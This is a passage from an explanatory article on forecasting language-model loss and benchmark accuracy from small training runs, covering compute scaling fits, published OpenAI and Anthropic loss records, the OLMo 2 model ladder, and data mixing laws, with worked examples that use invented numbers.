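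Even so, the extrapolation was very long. With an exponent of −0.18, multiplying compute by 10,000 removes about 81% of the reducible loss, so most of what remains is the fitted floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits could disagree badly at only 300 times the largest training compute. The wide range of OpenAI's small runs may have helped, because it makes it easier to see where a curve begins to bend. The smallest run in the plot used less than a billionth of GPT-4's compute, so the small runs covered a factor of more than 100,000, compared with about 240 for the small models of Brandfonbrener and colleagues.

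OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's programming ability. It divided all but the hardest HumanEval problems into groups and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate on each group. Most of these forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

### Forecasting Llama 3's loss on benchmark answers

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used compute to predict a benchmark loss, which is closer to what a developer with a new corpus needs to forecast. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on its planned data, with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. At each budget it tried several splits of the compute between parameters and tokens, then fitted a parabola to find the best one.

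The best number of tokens grew with training compute C as C^0.53, slightly faster than the best number of parameters. Balancing every run in the same way can therefore mean following the best ratio of tokens to parameters as it slowly rises, rather than keeping the ratio fixed. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the fit gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta built the flagship Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters.

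To forecast the benchmark result, Meta measured the best models' loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge, adjusted for answer length. It fitted a straight line to these losses against the logarithm of compute and extended the line to the flagship's compute budget. It then converted the predicted loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models and the older Llama 2 models.

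Meta calls the forecast quite accurate and says it only slightly underestimated the flagship model's final performance. Meta describes the extrapolation as four orders of magnitude, though 3.8 × 10^25 is 3,800 times 10^22.

This is weaker evidence about loss than it seems, because the reported success was in predicting accuracy. The flagship answered nearly all the questions correctly, and the S-shaped curve is almost flat at such high accuracy, so a fairly large error in the predicted loss would hardly have changed the predicted accuracy. The straight line also sets no minimum loss, so it must eventually fail, even if it held far enough for this model.

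Predicting accuracy may not require predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute. A simple power law fit well on several benchmarks, and this direct method extrapolated better than predicting loss first. It too required a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

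### How far the corpus and the recipe move the curve

If a new corpus or recipe moves the curve only a little, an old compute-only fit might still be useful. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how far public corpora and recipes moved the curve between 2019 and 2025.

For each year, the researchers chose a public corpus and a published model recipe, then trained different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. The combinations show how a 2019 recipe performs on a 2025 corpus, and the reverse.

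At 10^19 operations, newer corpora improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, meaning they need about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Newer models improved it by a factor of 3.7. The effects of corpus and recipe were mostly independent, and their sum explained 88% of the variance in scores.

Patel and Han did not compare the models' losses on a fixed text, because the result would have depended on which corpus the text resembled. For example, a model trained on OpenWebText has an advantage in predicting pages from OpenWebText. A model trained on UltraFineWeb could have a higher loss on those pages and still answer more questions correctly. A third text would have the same problem, because it would also be closer to some corpora than to others.

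Instead, they used the average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. These scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random seeds. Using OLMES may also favour newer corpora, because their makers filter pages partly by what has improved models in past tests, and those tests probably resemble the ones in OLMES. Some of the twelvefold gain could come from this similarity.

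The size of the gain may not carry over to large models either. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity. For a large model, strict filtering can leave so little text that training has to repeat it many times, which does more harm than including some poor pages. They also argue that the main benefit of better recipes was making very large runs possible, which experiments with small models can't measure.

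In terms of the formula, a constant efficiency gain g replaces C with gC:

L = a(gC)^b + c

That multiplies a by g^b and leaves b unchanged, so a developer could measure g on small runs and use it at any scale. The formula assumes that g doesn't change with compute. It also assumes that c stays the same, which is doubtful for a new corpus.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is worth a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If the gain g rises smoothly between those budgets, it grows as about C^0.11, and a reducible loss that fell as C^(−0.18) under the old design falls as C^(−0.20) under the new one. A developer who applied the gain of 1.1 from small runs to the large run would badly underestimate the new design. If a corpus's benefit shrinks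 with scale, as Patel and Han suspect, a developer relying on small runs would overestimate it.

### OpenAI's record and the difference between time and compute

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's losses for 13 base models, meaning models before later training such as reinforcement learning, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published them to argue for shared safety limits based partly on loss. All the losses were measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November.

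Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They fitted loss against release date with two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the fit estimates two slopes, a level and a break date from about a dozen points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on the choice of fit.

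These lines describe a trend over time, whereas the GPT-4 forecast used a trend over compute. To see the difference, suppose that OpenAI had kept the same corpus and recipe throughout, and that its training compute grew by a factor of r every year. After t years:

L = a(C0)^b × r^(bt) + c

Here C0 is the compute at the start. The reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. With b at −0.18, compute growing fourfold a year and the reducible loss starting at 0.50 nats, the drops in the first three years would be 0.11, 0.09 and 0.07 nats. The loss curve would therefore flatten over time under steady scaling, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

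Faster growth in compute could produce such a break. At any given loss, the slope over time is (L − c) × b × ln r, so for the slope to become seven times as steep, the yearly growth factor r has to become r^7. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 16,000-fold a year, which is impossible, so nearly all the change would have to come from better data and methods. But if compute had been growing by only 30% a year, it would have to grow about 6.3-fold a year, which is ordinary. The same break could therefore come from a breakthrough in training methods or from a return to normal scaling.

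Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these explanations. That plot still wouldn't give a compute-only fit like the GPT-4 forecast, because the corpus and recipe changed from model to model.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues for the more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used compute that it had not been able to use before. gw thinks METR should have included this as the explanation to beat. If it is right, part of the fall since February is a one-off gain, and it would be a mistake to extend the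 steep line for long.

The forecast depends heavily on which slope is used. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, loss would reach 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate and in nearly three years at the slower rate.

METR also considered why the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no break in early 2026. METR's own index shows none either. According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues proposed on December 5 that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. A base model's loss measures how well it predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. OpenAI's earlier progress may have come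 more from using those tokens well and its recent progress more from lower loss, while the index rose steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis.

The way loss was measured could also have affected the shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, worries that the numbers may not account for OpenAI's switch to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which came with GPT-4o. Because larger tokens raise the loss per token, an uncorrected switch would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve too flat. It could not by itself produce the steep fall two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

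### Anthropic's record, and what loss can forecast

Anthropic published its own losses on December 4, 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presents them as a response to OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now the company's chief science officer. The values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, include the following:

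| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Each company used its own data and units, so these losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but the shapes of the two loss trends can. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year until the November model, so the pace doubled by this rough calculation from the end points. METR also found a speed-up, though a less distinct one than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

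Release dates can also lag behind research progress. Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 and Fable 5.2, which the company released later, had almost the same loss, at 0.237. If the delay between training and release changes, a plot by release date will show a change of pace even when research has continued at the same speed.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, including for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Compute has become a worse guide to a model's strength. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, often much less, because better methods had reduced the compute needed. A curve of loss against compute from an older recipe would not have reflected those improvements.

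But a forecast of a base model's loss is not a forecast of the finished product. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, both report how OpenAI's models scored on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but reinforcement learning after pretraining made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper limit.

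Brandfonbrener and colleagues avoid this problem because their benchmark forecasts cover only the base model. A developer choosing a corpus for a reasoning model has to assume that the better base model will still be better after reinforcement learning.

### Did newer models just train on more code?

In its record, OpenAI compares models trained on different corpora by their losses on one fixed text, a comparison Patel and Han avoided. The text is code, and training has emphasized code more in recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that these models' loss on the text could therefore have fallen faster than their general ability rose.

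Ivanov replied in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* with measurements of 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous material. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers.

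Ivanov then fitted each model's ECI score to its release date and its base model's loss, with an R² of 0.90. For a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52% of the yearly improvement came from something other than lower loss, probably post-training and better use of long answers. This agrees with the pattern in the OpenAI models above.

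The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov used losses on code, web text or miscellaneous material. Average losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, though losses on individual datasets did not always. Ivanov therefore concludes that measuring loss on code doesn't matter much.

The evidence supports that conclusion for comparisons among these open models, but it only partly addresses the objection to OpenAI's record. The models vary more than a hundredfold in size, and larger models usually predict every kind of text better, which alone would produce a strong correlation between loss on code and loss on web text. If every model released in 2026 had an extra advantage of 0.03 nats on code, the correlation would barely fall, even though 0.03 nats is more than OpenAI's yearly improvement before the break.

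Ivanov also could not test OpenAI's models, and is unsure whether the findings apply to closed models. OpenAI could measure the same 13 base models on recent prose that none of them had trained on. If the curve bends as sharply there as it does on code, a larger share of code in the training data can't be the main reason for the bend.

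## Predicting benchmark loss from model size and data: the OLMo 2 model ladder

The OLMo 2 model ladder is a series of small models trained in the same way as two larger OLMo 2 language models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its models and training data, built it in 2024 to forecast the larger models' accuracy on individual multiple-choice benchmarks. Unlike a curve of loss against compute, the ladder can be used to forecast accuracy, and to make forecasts for a model whose ratio of tokens to parameters differs from that of the small models.

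### From size and data to accuracy

The forecast has two steps. The first fits the Chinchilla formula to the ladder models' benchmark losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on one benchmark, so every benchmark has its own five constants. The second step converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

At very high loss, accuracy is b, which should be near the accuracy of random guessing. As loss falls, accuracy rises towards a + b. L0 is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. Meta used a similar curve for Llama 3, but predicted the loss from compute alone.

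The ladder has four model sizes. Each was trained separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for 16 models in all.

| Parameters | Fewest tokens | Most tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 38 billion |
| 370 million | 7.4 billion | 74 billion |
| 760 million | 15 billion | 152 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 260 billion |

The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. By the 6ND estimate, the whole ladder took about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, or 1% of the compute for the two targets together. The targets took about 80 and 190 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The ladder's compute is small only relative to targets of this size, since it was about five times that of the 3.3-billion-parameter models whose loss Brandfonbrener and colleagues were trying to predict.

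### One forecast through both steps

This example uses invented numbers. The loss fit for a four-option benchmark gives E = 0.50, A = 100, B = 246 and exponents of 0.3 for both N and D. The accuracy curve has b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 10 and L0 = 0.75.

For 7 billion parameters, the parameter term is 100 / 898.5 = 0.111, and for 4 trillion tokens, the data term is 246 / 6,034 = 0.041. The predicted benchmark loss is 0.50 + 0.111 + 0.041 = 0.652. At this loss, k(L − L0) in the accuracy curve is −0.98, so the forecast accuracy is 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + e^(−0.98)) = 75.9%. The largest ladder model would have a loss of 0.777 and an accuracy of 55.3%, so the forecast accuracy is well above any the ladder reached.

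The effect of an error in the predicted loss depends on where the model is on the curve. If the predicted loss were 3% too high, the predicted accuracy would drop by 2.8 points, to 73.1%. The same 3% error would lower it by 3.9 points at the midpoint of the curve, but by only 1.3 points at a loss of 0.55, where the curve is flattening out. Errors in the two steps can also cancel, so the final prediction can be accurate even if both fits are poor.

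In the results first published in December 2024, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy on four benchmarks. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, which is large compared with an expected gain of perhaps 20 points over the largest ladder model, as in the example. The less predictable benchmarks were often those where a model's score varied a lot between checkpoints, so some of the error may come from noise in the targets' own scores, which no forecasting method could remove. Training fewer ladder models saved compute but tended to make the forecasts worse.

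The method also applies to a limited range of benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it relies on scoring a fixed set of answers, and that it isn't obvious which loss to use when a model has to write a program or produce its own exact answer.

### Why N and D need separate terms

The two OLMo 2 target models were overtrained, meaning they were trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. They used about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, instead of around 20.

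In the worked example, the 7-billion-parameter model's compute could instead have trained a 37-billion-parameter model on 750 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. For that larger model, the formula predicts a loss of 0.635 and an accuracy of 78.2%. A compute-only curve fitted to small runs at 20 tokens per parameter would predict the same 78.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is 2.3 points too high.

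The ladder can separate the effects of N and D because it includes runs on four amounts of data for each model size, which the eight near-optimal runs in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' comparison could not do. But no ladder model was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, so the forecasts extrapolated to a higher ratio of tokens to parameters as well as to more compute.

There was already evidence that this kind of extrapolation can work. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three web corpora, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, N is √(C/6M) and D is √(CM/6). If N and D have the same exponent, and η is half of it, the formula becomes:

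L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) C^(−η)

Here a = A·6^η and b = B·6^η. The ratio M appears only in the bracket, so a given amount of overtraining multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor at every compute budget. In the worked example, going from 20 to 571 tokens per parameter raises the reducible loss by 13%, whether the budget is 10^19 or 10^23 operations. A developer can therefore measure this increase on tiny models. On logarithmic axes, the measured reducible losses fell along roughly parallel lines, one for each ratio, although runs at 5 tokens per parameter deviated from this pattern.

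Gadre and colleagues fitted the four constants to only five runs. Four of the models had 11 to 411 million parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The fifth had 11 million parameters and was trained on 320 tokens per parameter. They used the fit to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Training each of these larger models took roughly 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined, and the relative error was 0.7% for both.

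The researchers first trained 435 small models to find good settings, then chose five configurations that followed the overall trend. A developer who picked five configurations without such a search should expect larger errors.

Separating parameters (N) from tokens (D) may not help if the large model will have the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the small ones. *Skaling* treats a compute curve fitted only to runs at one ratio as an upper bound on how well a law could extrapolate at that ratio. However, such a curve can't be used to decide how to split compute between parameters and tokens.

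### An average is easier to predict than one benchmark

Gadre and colleagues also predicted error rates, using a simpler second step than the ladder's:

Error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

They use the loss on held-out web text from C4 as L for every benchmark. They added a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit and predicted the error rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The table gives the relative error of these predictions.

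| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means a forecast of 54% or 6%, neither of which is useful. Yet the forecasts of the average across tasks were very accurate, presumably because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. The 0.05% error for RedPajama must be partly luck, since the same method missed the average for the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model by 3.6%.

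The choice of tasks also helped, because Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat guessing by 10 points. The accuracy step depended heavily on its largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without that model in the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

An average can hide differences that matter when choosing between corpora. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on C4 and the Pile had different strengths at nearly the same loss on general text. The ladder uses each benchmark's own loss, which is an improvement here because that loss can reflect such differences.

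### Skipping the loss

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-option benchmark, an accuracy of 55% gives Q = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, and −ln Q is 0.916. If ten times the compute brings accuracy to 65%, −ln Q falls to 0.629, a factor of 0.686. Another tenfold increase should multiply it by the same factor, giving 0.431 and an accuracy of about 74%. The formula has two constants per benchmark, compared with nine for the ladder, and still produces an S-shaped curve.

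The OLMo 2 model ladder was fitted to training runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used to predict results for models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, at 5.6. It was 3.0 points on HellaSwag, 1.9 on ARC-Easy and 0.7 on ARC-Challenge.

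The next table compares this with a more flexible direct formula, which allows one bend, and with two forecasts that use benchmark loss as an intermediate step. The last column gives the root-mean-square error on the models used for fitting.

| Method | Relative error on larger models | Error in points | Error on fitted models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 2.0% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
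| Direct, power law with a bend | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Through loss, straight line to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Through loss, S-curve to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues describe these as averages over all their benchmarks. But the two direct rows match their separate results for only five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. So the comparison seems to leave out word problems and programming, where the direct formula did worst in relative terms.

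Their explanation is that errors in the predicted loss grow when the second step converts it into accuracy. This surely happens, as the worked example illustrates, but the two-step forecasts also had larger average errors on the models used for fitting, before any extrapolation. Some of the gap could therefore come from the S-curve fits themselves. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this curve as sensitive to its starting values and settings, and proposes using item response theory instead, a method from educational testing that models success on individual questions.

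This result shows that predicting something smooth in the first step doesn't guarantee a more reliable two-step forecast. It isn't quite a test of the ladder, though, because the two-step forecasts in the table predict loss from compute, without separate terms for N and D, and extrapolate by a factor of less than 7.

The direct approach can also handle overtraining. Replacing A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β gave an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs that used either 160 tokens per parameter or more than 6 × 10^21 operations.

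Perhaps no fixed formula suits every benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on published checkpoints to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves that map loss to accuracy. The method requires part of the target model's training history, or something like it, which a developer with a few small runs may not have.

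### When the small models are guessing

Both ways of predicting accuracy fail when the small models answer almost no questions correctly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Delphi, a ladder of open models with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The goal was to predict the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 25.9%. Every model below 10^22 operations scored 2% or less.

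An S-curve fitted directly to accuracy and compute predicted accuracy 13 points too low when it used models up to 10^20 operations, and still 12 points too low with models up to 10^22. The two-step forecast predicted the loss on worked solutions from compute, then accuracy from that loss. When fitted only to the small models, it predicted almost no correct answers at any scale and missed by 16 to 24 points. Loss fell steadily across these models, but their accuracies were all near zero, so the data for the second step didn't show where accuracy would start to rise.

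Delphi's developers avoided this problem by fitting the second step to outside models, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description page for one of the models. When van Adrichem and colleagues added eleven outside models to the fit, the S-curve fit well, but the forecasts still failed when the loss had to be extrapolated far. The target was close to the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in loss causes a large error in accuracy. A developer training a model stronger than every public one would also have no suitable outside models to use.

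The researchers make the benchmark easier to varying degrees. In the most accurate version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the small model writes, and a hint level H sets how strongly. Even weak models then get some problems right. The researchers fit accuracy with one S-curve, as a function of a weighted sum of H and the logarithm of compute, then set H to zero to forecast accuracy on the ordinary benchmark. Their forecast was within 3 points using models of up to 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the target's compute.

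That accuracy depended on repeated training runs. The average error over nine choices of small models was 3.3 points with up to three random seeds at each budget, but 10.2 points with only the original seed. A developer with only enough compute for eight runs couldn't repeat them all.

### What a developer could reuse on a new corpus

None of the direct formula's fitted constants can obviously be reused on a new corpus. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, using 44 compute budgets, and fitted new constants for each benchmark. The formula still described the results well on eight tasks. The C4 models scored at chance on code and mathematics, so the formula could not be fitted to those results. Even for their main mixture, the researchers used only runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points. Eight small runs on a new corpus might all fall below that threshold on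 a hard benchmark.

The second step of the method, which predicts error rate from benchmark loss, might carry over to a new corpus, although the fit from N and D to benchmark loss has to be redone for each one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the relation between benchmark loss and error rate was roughly the same for all six corpora they tested. They interpret this to mean that the corpus affects accuracy only through its effect on benchmark loss.

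If that is right, a developer could fit the accuracy curve to the reference models, including the large one, and apply it to losses forecast for the new corpus. The large model is especially useful because it adds a measurement of accuracy at a loss that the small runs don't reach. Gadre and colleagues' experience with their 1.4-billion-parameter model suggests that one such measurement can matter a lot.

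The corpora may not follow the same curve at high losses on SciQ and HellaSwag, where weak models lie. On MMLU, many of the small models scored near chance, so their agreement isn't evidence that the curves will still coincide once accuracy starts to rise. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also had trouble finding a formula for the shared relation, even though the points lay close together.

Krajewski and colleagues' published results could be used to test this directly. Someone could fit the curve from benchmark loss to accuracy on the models trained on their mixture, then use it with the same constants to predict the accuracy of the models trained on C4. The two corpora differ in their share of code and mathematics, and the models are large enough to score well above chance on several benchmarks.

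Even a perfect conversion from loss to accuracy would not remove the error in the loss forecast. General train-to-test prediction missed HellaSwag loss by 1.6% on average and ARC-Easy loss by 10.2%. In the worked example, overestimating the loss by those amounts would lower the predicted accuracy by 1.5 and 10.4 points. For a benchmark like ARC-Easy, a developer would gain more from extra runs that improve the loss forecast than from a better conversion to accuracy.

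## Predicting the loss of a data mixture that has not been trained on

Every forecast described so far has used at least a few training runs on the new corpus. A developer can skip these runs when the new corpus combines familiar sources, such as web pages, books and code, in different proportions. The developer instead fits a formula, called a data mixing law, to the losses from runs on other mixtures. The formula predicts loss from each source's share of the training tokens, including for shares that nobody has tried.

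### An exponential law for the shares

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two sources. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and general web pages, with code making up 25% to 75%. Among models of the same size and training length, part of the loss on each source did not depend on the mixture. The rest shrank by the same factor with every equal increase in that source's share, which is an exponential curve. For M sources, the formula becomes:

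L_i = c_i + k_i e^(t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + ... + t_iM h_M)

L_i is the loss on text from source i, and h_j is the share of source j. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove at this model size and training length, and k_i sets the scale of the rest. Each t_ij describes how source j affects loss on source i, and a negative value means source j helps. Because the shares add up to 1, more of one source means less of another, so only the differences between the t values matter.

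A model can predict some code without having trained on any, so its loss on code is finite even when the share of code is zero. A power law in the shares, though a more common choice, would make that loss infinite.

Ye and colleagues then trained on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted the formula to 24 of them and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average errors were 0.037 nats on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

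The target text doesn't have to come from one of the sources. If its composition is known, its loss is a weighted sum of the losses on the sources. If its composition is unknown, the developer can assume that it consists of several hidden components, each following the exponential law, and fit their weights too. The target could also be a benchmark, although Ye and colleagues tested the method on ordinary text.

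### Three mixtures and a fourth

Suppose a developer has trained the same small model on three mixtures of web pages and code. All the losses in this example are invented.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.350 |
| 30% | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.290 |
| 50% | 1.84 | 2.74 | 2.290 |
| 40% (predicted) | 1.92 | 2.65 | 2.281 |

With two sources, the formula reduces to L = c + k e^(th), where h is the share of code. Three runs are just enough to fit the constants c, k and t.

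The loss on code falls by 0.20 when the share of code rises from 10% to 30%, and by 0.16 when it rises from 30% to 50%. Each 20-point increase therefore multiplies the removable part of the loss by 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. The first increase removes a fifth of that part, so the removable part is 0.20 × 5 = 1.00 at 10% code, which leaves c = 1.20. Going from 10% to 40% is 1.5 increases of 20 points, so the predicted loss is 1.20 + 1.00 × 0.8^1.5 = 1.92.

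The loss on web pages rises by 0.08 and then 0.16, so the factor is 2 and c is 2.42. The forecast is 2.42 + 0.08 × 2^1.5 = 2.65. If both losses matter equally, 40% code is also almost exactly the best mixture on the fitted curves, and its predicted average loss is lower than that of any of the three mixtures the developer trained.

This forecast is easy because 40% code lies between mixtures already tried. If noise had raised the middle code loss from 2.00 to 2.01, c would have dropped from 1.20 to about 0.40, but the forecast at 40% would have risen by only 0.007 nats. At 90% code, far outside the data, the forecast would have fallen by 0.058 nats. Ye and colleagues argue more generally that predicting a new mixture is mostly interpolation, because shares can only range from 0 to 1, and that many formulas do it well.

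### Adding training steps and model size

The exponential law holds only for one model size and training length. To fit it at the size of a large model, a developer would have to train that large model on every mixture. Ye and colleagues avoid this by estimating the large model's losses first:

1. Train models of several small sizes on each mixture.
2. For each mixture and size, fit a power law to loss against training steps and extend it to the large model's number of steps.
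3. For each mixture, fit a power law to these predicted losses against model size and extend it to the large model's size.
4. Fit the exponential law to the predicted large-model losses and use it to predict the loss on a new mixture.

They used two separate power laws because fitting the whole Chinchilla formula at once proved unstable.

The test used RedPajama, which has seven sources, for training and the validation text of The Pile as the target. The small models had 70 to 410 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, on 20 mixtures. The large model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which took about eight times the compute of the largest small run. When trained on the mixture that the method chose, the large model matched the default mixture's final loss after 73% of the steps. The default mixture would have needed an estimated 48% more steps to match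 the chosen mixture's final loss.

The results from Ye and colleagues are better evidence that the method can choose a mixture than that it can forecast the mixture's loss. They compared predicted and actual losses at full size for only two mixtures, the default and the chosen one. The method ranked the two correctly but predicted losses that were too low. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the power laws for training steps and model size. Errors in those two fits pass directly into the third, which relates loss to the mixture.

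The small runs also took between five and six times as much compute as the single large run, by the 6ND estimate. The method saved compute only in comparison with training the large model on all 20 mixtures. Ye and colleagues expect the small runs to need between a fiftieth and a fifth of the target run's compute when power laws can extrapolate over a much larger range.

### One formula for size, tokens and mixture

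Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into a single formula. Their additive law for the loss on a given target is:

L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ_1 + ... + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The last two terms are from the Chinchilla law. The new term is small when the mixture has plenty of the sources that help with the target. Each source has its own usefulness C and exponent γ, so the law has 5 + 2k constants for k sources, or 19 for seven sources.

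Their joint law keeps this term but lets A and B depend on the mixture as well:

A = (a_1 h_1 + ... + a_k h_k)^p and B = (b_1 h_1 + ... + b_k h_k)^q

It has 5 + 4k constants, or 33 for seven sources. Each target needs its own fit under either law.

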